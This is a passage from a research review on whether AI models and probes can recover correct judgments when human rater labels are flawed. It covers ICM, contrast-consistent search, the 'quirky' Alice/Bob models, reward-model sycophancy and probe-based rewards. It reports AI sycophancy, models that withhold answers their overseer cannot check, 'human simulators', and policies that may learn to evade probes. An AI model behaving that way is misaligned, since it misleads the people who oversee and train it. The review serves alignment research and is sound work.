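| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 28% |

The models were right in about 46 per cent of all disputes, so replacing every disputed label would have made the data slightly worse. But when their confidence was above 95 per cent, they were right more than two-thirds of the time. Nahum and colleagues therefore cleaned a smaller model's training data by flipping only the labels that the language models confidently disputed. This improved the smaller model by up to 4 per cent, while flipping random labels did not help.

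The experts were two of the paper's authors, and they agreed on only about 76 per cent of cases before discussing their differences. They also re-examined only labels that the models disagreed with, so any mistake the models shared with the original raters still counts as correct. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, and current models would probably be right in more of the disagreements. The pattern still suggests that a model can improve on its raters by overruling them selectively, even when its judgment is no better than theirs overall.

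### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

Selective overruling and ICM both depend on the model judging what the developer wants it to judge. To show what happens when it doesn't, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since the model's judgment of a poem's quality doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun.

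No method could have guessed this rule without labels, but the test shows that raters contribute information about what the developer wants. A developer who wants short answers, or a particular policy on medical advice, has to communicate that somehow. Wen and colleagues propose writing these preferences down as principles and using ICM to label which answer follows them better. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

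A harder problem arises when the instructions are clear but the model follows a different concept anyway. Canavan and colleagues looked for this in several datasets. In their test described earlier, a professor's stated opinion lowered accuracy far more than superficial changes such as rewriting a solution in another tense. They suspect this is because an opinion is more salient to the model.

Their most striking result comes from LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method followed prompts to judge political leaning, but when prompted to judge factual accuracy, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were some combinations of many probes. In a similar test on comments from a news site, the prompt was to judge whether comments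 were sexually explicit, and all but one method produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

Mutual predictability does not protect against this. If a model can infer a statement's political leaning from the other statements more easily than it can infer its truth, labels for political leaning will score higher. Those labels are also coherent, so a check for contradictions may find nothing wrong. On TruthfulQA, the most coherent labels happened to be the true ones, but a developer working on questions without known answers would have no way to tell whether the labels tracked truth or something else.

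Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM itself, however. They tested ways of prompting a model and of training probes on its internal activations, but no methods that fine-tune the model and none of the weak-to-strong methods. Their closest substitute for ICM was bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next round, and after several rounds the last set of labels becomes the final prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had found this about as accurate as prompting with ICM's labels, with much less compute. This suggests that ICM's elaborate search may not be the source of its success. It also makes it likely that ICM would share the weakness, but somebody would have to run it on LIAR to find out.

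Confidence was unreliable too. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to word problems with political opinions, including typical liberal and conservative claims about what should happen. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the opinions. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but all of them gave the opinions scores almost as extreme as those for the arithmetic. This is a problem for any scheme that trusts a model when it confidently contradicts a rater, because the model may be just as confident on questions with no factual answer.

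Some of the methods also did worse when every solution in the training data was correct. Comparing two answers largely avoids that problem, because each pair can appear in both orders, so exactly half of the resulting claims are true.

### From easy cases to hard ones

A compromise is to use human labels only where people are reliable and hope that the model applies the same standard to harder cases. Hase and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, and Canavan and colleagues report that the approach has since done well on various datasets. For example, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple true and false statements and found they also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's results with easy examples, described earlier, were more mixed.

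Labels on easy cases contain few mistakes for the model to copy. Unlike unsupervised methods, they also specify which concept the model should use. But as in the SmartVault example, correct labels on easy cases fit a human simulator as well as they fit a direct translator.

Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to their own datasets. On LIAR, its predictions followed political leaning like the others, although its training statements had nothing to do with politics. It was also overconfident about political opinions. Adding more kinds of simple statement to the training data made little difference in preliminary tests. Statements about numbers are very different from political claims, so easy fact-checking questions might have worked better.

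They then combined the approaches, for instance by training a probe on both easy labelled statements and unlabelled hard examples. They hoped to use the hard examples to find which concepts are salient and the easy labels to rule out the wrong ones. This helped in only some tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers could miss such failures, because they most need these methods where they have no correct answers to test them against.

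### Can expert opinion settle it?

One task of that kind is judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including some newer than Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5.

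This seems to contradict the idea that stronger base models judge better, but whether it does depends on how reliable the labels are. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Each benchmark label records one researcher's preference, and it was included only if that researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues applied these filters because the unfiltered preferences were almost useless as a standard. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 per cent of the time.

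The 77 per cent measures how often researchers agree, which can be higher or lower than how often they are right. If all the researchers are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, two of them would agree on 77 per cent of pairs when each is right on about 87 per cent. Under these assumptions, a model that matches the labels on 60 per cent of pairs would be right on about 64 per cent. Random errors in the labels therefore explain little of the model's shortfall.

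Shared errors could explain more. If most of the researchers overrate a fashionable technique, a model that judged it correctly would lose points. In the recorded discussions, about 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21 per cent came from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, a question that may have no correct answer.

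There is good evidence that the models also made real mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which better judgment could not justify. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected.

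Neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to think. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models had used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, so its score may underestimate what it knows.

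The result looks different when experiments can show who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems. The model under test chose each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempt with less than half as much computing time for experiments. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency, but even its lower end is above the human level.

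*TasteVal* tests a different skill, since a model that can see the results of its experiments doesn't have to judge a plan in advance. Its contrast with *TASTE* therefore doesn't prove that the researchers' labels in *TASTE* are wrong. A better test would be to carry out a sample of the proposals on which models and researchers disagree, and compare whose choices produced more useful results. That would work for proposals to improve a measurable defence, but not for research on the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, where expert opinion is the only standard available and so nobody could show that a model judged better than the experts.

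## Does a model that copies errors still hold the right answer, and can training bring it out?

A reward model that repeats its raters' mistakes may have lost the correct judgment during training, or it may still compute that judgment and leave it out of the score. In the second case, a developer could try to read the judgment from the model's internal activations, or change how training uses the flawed labels. Researchers have tried both, mostly on language models that answer questions.

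### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) taught models to make mistakes so that they could test whether a model keeps knowledge it has learned not to use. They built 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with correct labels and a second set of labels that follow a plausible but faulty rule. In the addition set, the faulty rule labels a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, so 43 + 25 = 78 is labeled true and 43 + 25 = 68 is labeled false. In another set, the faulty rule labels a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

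The researchers fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and faulty when it contained "Bob". Each "quirky" model therefore learned two ways to answer the same question.

The next step was to train probes, each of which computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and leaves the model unchanged. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to identify either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because for Alice these are the same. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which it learned.

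Probes on the middle layers usually still identified the correct answer for Bob, even though the model's output was wrong. Mallen and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best probe reached 0.79, while a probe fitted to Bob's labels reached 0.53 and one fitted to correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75 per cent of the gap.

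Learning to make errors removed almost no information about the correct answers from the model. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts reached 0.86 even in the final layer, almost the same as for Alice's. Finding the truth in the late layers without those labels was less reliable, because some probes trained on Alice's prompts switched to Bob's answers when the model's output did. A standard reward model's head reads the final layer, so a developer looking for knowledge that the score leaves out should probably look in earlier layers.

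Mallen and colleagues trained most of their models to make errors by updating only a small set of added parameters. When they updated all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery on the hard test fell from 76 to 69 per cent. More capable base models made recovery easier.

### Why a rater's blind spot is harder to separate

The names make this test easier than the problem with real raters. Alice's examples kept training each model to give correct answers. When a reward model's raters all share a habit, it sees only mistaken labels wherever the habit applies, and nothing in the prompt indicates that another rater would have chosen differently.

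Alice's labels also train the probe away from Bob's rule. A probe that followed the rule would classify 43 + 25 = 68 as false, but Alice's label marks it as true. Suppose instead that raters favour confident answers, and a developer trains a probe only on comparisons the raters certainly judged correctly. If the better answer was also the more confident one in most of those comparisons, a probe for confidence fits the labels nearly as well as a probe for truth. To separate the two, the developer needs correct labels for some comparisons in which confidence misled the raters, which requires already knowing that the raters favour confidence. Without those labels, the probe could match the raters' judgments on every case anyone can check and repeat their mistakes on the rest.

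*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a harder test, in which a model withholds correct answers when it predicts that its overseer doesn't know them.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the probes' outputs in every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example departed from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. This method needs no examples of the error, but it works only if the error looks unusual inside the model. If a reward model also prefers confident answers in easy comparisons, that preference would be part of the normal pattern and the detector would not flag it.

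### Searching for truth without labels

A probe that needs no labels would be useful if every available label might contain the raters' errors. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, developed it with colleagues at Berkeley and Peking University.

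CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both statements and subtracts the average for all "yes" statements from one and the average for all "no" statements from the other, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

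$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. With this term alone, the probe could answer 0.5 every time. The second term prevents this because it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

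The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since swapping "true" and "false" in every answer leaves it unchanged. In their evaluation, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever of the two readings gave higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on correct labels. The most relevant test for copying began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, to get the model to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so the model's activations still contained the right answers when its output imitated the wrong ones.

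Burns, Ye and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can satisfy it using any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe can give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when a question contains the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, although the probe uses no information about which answer is right. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so experiments were needed to test whether training finds them.

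CCS probes often detected something other than the right answer. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many CCS probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Two standard methods that look for the main patterns in the activations, without checking for consistency, failed in the same way. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

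A third test left the opinion unstated. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice correctly sorted texts by topic, except those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not have tracked a belief at all. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, a probe could succeed by checking whether her word matched the word at the end. Their wider argument, which doesn't depend on this detail, is that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what various groups believe, and that those beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Adding more consistency checks may therefore not help, because raters' opinions would pass most of them too. Canavan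 and colleagues found the same weakness in newer methods that rely on salience.

Mallen and colleagues' results are more favourable to CCS in one respect. When they trained it on Alice's easy questions, it rarely switched to Bob's answers, and it recovered 54 per cent of the gap on his hard ones. But CCS is attractive mainly because it can also train on questions nobody can label. When they used it that way, on all the data at once, recovery fell to 15 per cent, possibly because mixed data contains more prominent features that CCS finds instead of truth.

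CCS requires no knowledge of the raters' errors, so it also has no way to exclude them. A developer can tell that a probe has found the wrong feature only by testing it on questions with known answers where that feature and the truth differ. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results for probes trained with a small amount of supervision, which generalized reasonably well.

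### Probes and reward models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, used a probe as the reward model. A separate language model receives the policy's answer and a question about whether the text is truthful, and the probe on that model's activations produces the reward. The thesis trained two versions of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, against this reward on QNLI, a task about whether a passage answers a question. Their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 81.2 per cent and from 69.0 to 87.0 per cent. Each was trained on at most about 8,000 examples and also gained about 1.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

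The probe behind these gains was trained on 10,000 correct labels. Its AUROC on this task was 0.94, while an unsupervised probe on the same model scored 0.54, close to guessing. So the thesis shows that a policy can learn from a probe's output, but doesn't show that a probe can overcome bad labels. The probe's rewards were also more or less arbitrary on answers other than "yes" or "no", a failure that wouldn't show up in its average accuracy. The policies drifted towards these answers until Macijauskas gave all such answers a reward of −1.

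*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) later probed reward models trained on preferences to measure how well they capture six dimensions of preference. The sycophancy test in *One Bias After Another* is more directly relevant because it includes only questions that each reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The table shows how often the model favoured the user's answer when the user suggested one.

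| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Some correct rankings without a suggestion will have been lucky guesses, especially for DeBERTa, the weakest model. But luck can hardly explain the results of the Allen Institute model, which almost always chose the right answer when the user suggested it and usually didn't when the user suggested another. That model could evidently identify many right answers that it then scored too low. The two Skywork models built on Qwen had the same reward training, but the larger one followed wrong suggestions much less often.

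The paper then tried to remove biases from the trained models. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", did the same for direct versions of the same answers, and took the difference. If $\mathbf{p}$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation for a new answer, the reward head receives

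$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

which no longer varies along that direction.

Before this change, all five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, and hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. Afterwards, each model scored the direct version of an answer higher on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged version higher on questions it had ranked wrongly. The models therefore held some information about their own reliability that a general bias against hedging had hidden. The method can also remove useful information. In a related test of stated confidence, it doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness for one Qwen model but cut it by more than half for both Llama models when applied at full strength.

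The same approach worked for length but failed for sycophancy. Every change that reduced agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. A reward model may have no separate component for "agrees when it shouldn't", so a linear method would have nothing to remove.

This kind of correction only works on a bias that someone has identified and can illustrate with matched pairs. It could fail unnoticed if the model's preference moved to a related feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Beigi and colleagues, 2026) found that answers exploiting length bias and answers exploiting sycophancy occupy almost the same region of a reward model's internal space, and that a policy trained to exploit one also did more of the other. A general benchmark is unlikely to reveal such a shift. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent after the length,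 position and hedging directions were removed together.

### Telling the model who is judging

Friedl and colleagues prove a limit on what can be achieved by changing the training instead of the trained model. No training method whose feedback depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model instead of a human simulator, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem gives no estimate of how often the dishonest model results, and a method may still make the honest one more likely in practice.

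Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to bring out the right answer by describing the evaluator in the prompt. Ordinary training rewards a model for pleasing a flawed evaluator without indicating that the evaluator is flawed. In their method, each training example has a label that describes how reliable or biased its evaluator is. When people use the model, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model learns to connect each mistake with the kind of evaluator who rewards it, and drops the mistake when the description changes.

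In the first experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles written from strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative positions. They trained one version with each article's correct position as a label, one with shuffled labels and one without labels. They then gave each version 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposite sides of a political topic, and measured how evenly it handled the two sides. They asked the two versions trained with labels for "unbiased" writing.

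| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels (ECT) | 64.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | 82.0% |

Correct labels helped, and the shuffled version shows that the extra text alone did not. ECT prevented a little under half of the damage. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, did best, though it refused more requests, with a refusal score of 0.087 compared with 0.005 for ECT. A Claude model graded the answers and a closely related one had written the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat these effect sizes as only indicative.

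This was also a favourable case because the articles leaned in both directions. "Unbiased" lies between progressive and conservative, so the model could interpolate. If raters all overvalue confident answers, their errors all lean one way, and a model would have to extrapolate beyond anything in its labels.

The second experiment tested sycophancy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, and agreeing earned $s$, the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer earned more than correcting it whenever $s$ was above 1. ECT included the value of $s$ in the prompt and set it to zero at test time.

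| Model | Agrees with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels (ECT) | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| Not trained | 47.4% | 52.6% |

These averages cover nine runs of each trained version. In six of the ECT runs, the model learned to use the label. In the other three, it stayed about as sycophantic as before training, so the ECT average describes neither group well.

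Here, too, part of the training data already rewarded the truth. Whenever $s$ was below 1, honesty earned more reward than agreement, and the model could see this from the label. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, this was true of about half the examples. Without a label, a model that always agreed would have earned as much reward on average as one that always told the truth. The experiment shows that a label can separate good feedback from bad when training contains both. It doesn't test what happens when every available evaluator makes the same mistake.

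To use ECT on human preferences, a developer would need to know how reliable each judgment was, perhaps from the rater's expertise or the time spent. Neither would reveal errors that experts share with everyone else. A model could also take "a perfect evaluator" to mean somebody slightly more careful than the best rater in its data, as in the Alignment Research Center's counterexample to a series of judges. Its answers would then improve on every test people could check, and nobody would notice the remaining errors. Harris and colleagues have so far tested ECT on policies in simple tasks, not on a reward model.

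### Working out what the rater believed

A mistaken judgment can still contain accurate information about what the rater wants. In an early reinforcement-learning experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, and people rated those videos highly. A reward model that treats these ratings as correct learns that people like a hand in front of a ball. If the developers knew what people thought they saw, they could infer that people like grasping.

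Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this idea into a mathematical theory. They assume that a person thinks in terms of features, such as "the ball is grasped", and gives each feature $i$ a value $R_i$. The rating depends on how strongly the person believes each feature is present, $b_i$, while the behaviour's true worth to that person depends on how strongly it is actually present, $a_i$:

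$$\text{rating} = \sum_i b_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{true worth} = \sum_i a_i R_i$$

With a model of people's beliefs, a developer can use the ratings to work out how much people value each feature of a video, then apply those values to what really happened. Suppose the features are grasping a ball and knocking over a cup. A person gives a rating of 5 to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball and left the cup standing, and −2 to a video in which the hand only knocked over the cup. The value of grasping the ball is therefore 5, and the value of knocking over the cup is −2. If the hand in the first video was really just in front of the ball, the video's correct rating is 0, not 5.

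The ratings don't always determine the values. If raters believed that the hand had both grasped the ball and knocked over the cup in every video, and always gave a 3, the values could be 5 and −2, 3 and 0, or any other pair that adds up to 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings do determine the values if the beliefs people form across all the examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

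This method requires more knowledge of the rater than the other methods do. The developer has to know which features matter to the rater, what the rater believed in each case, and which features were actually present. Lang and Forré relax the first two requirements by allowing a model with extra features, as long as some linear translation recovers the rater's features and beliefs from it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their paper contains no experiments with real raters.

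For a reward model that scores text, the third requirement is often the original problem. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater lacks the skill to check a mathematical proof. A record that the rater believed the proof explains the high rating, but a developer still needs to know whether the proof is valid. The method therefore provides a way to combine facts with the rater's values, but it needs a reliable source of those facts, perhaps a probe.

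A wrong model of what raters believe can also fit their ratings perfectly. Suppose a rater saw that the hand had stopped in front of the ball and gave it a 5 for being careful. A developer who assumes the rater was fooled into seeing a grasp will conclude that grasping is worth 5 and carefulness is worth nothing, even though the rater made no mistake. Detecting this would require asking raters what they thought had happened as well as which behaviour they preferred.

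### Rewards from internal features

Probes can also supply rewards on questions that are expensive to check. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, first marked which claims in Gemma's long answers were false. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find likely false claims and to predict how Gemini would judge attempts to fix them.

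During reinforcement learning, Gemma revisited each suspicious claim and kept, withdrew or corrected it. The reward was the probe's estimate of whether the fix had worked, multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic. Using probes instead of Gemini cut the estimated cost of 300 training steps from about $344,000 to under $4,000.

The full system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from the fixes, and 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. These last two gains require the probes to keep running while people use the model. The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its gain didn't come from saying less.

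Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible fixes for each false claim and picked the best one twice, once with the probes and once by asking Gemma to grade its own fixes from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of a fix that its written grades did not. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma's grading was not.

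A small probe has less room to learn quirks than a full reward model does, because it can only use features the base model already represents. A fixed representation limits copying in Charikar and colleagues' theorem for the same reason. But a probe can still copy an error that the base model represents clearly, and a preference for confident wording is probably such an error.

Training against a probe also risks teaching the policy to hide what the probe detects. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the policy could affect the score only through its text. They saw no sign of evasion in 360 training steps, but say that longer training might produce it. The policy can still learn to produce text that misleads the frozen copy. *PAIR* (2026) reports that simple probes for correctness also fail in multi-turn conversations when earlier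 turns contain errors.

The method doesn't need a description of the grader's errors, but it assumes that the grader's labels are mostly right. In this experiment, Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the results. The researchers checked samples by hand, which should catch obvious mistakes. But if Gemini regularly accepted a kind of false claim that the researchers also believed, the probes could learn to reward it, and the final evaluation would count those claims as true.
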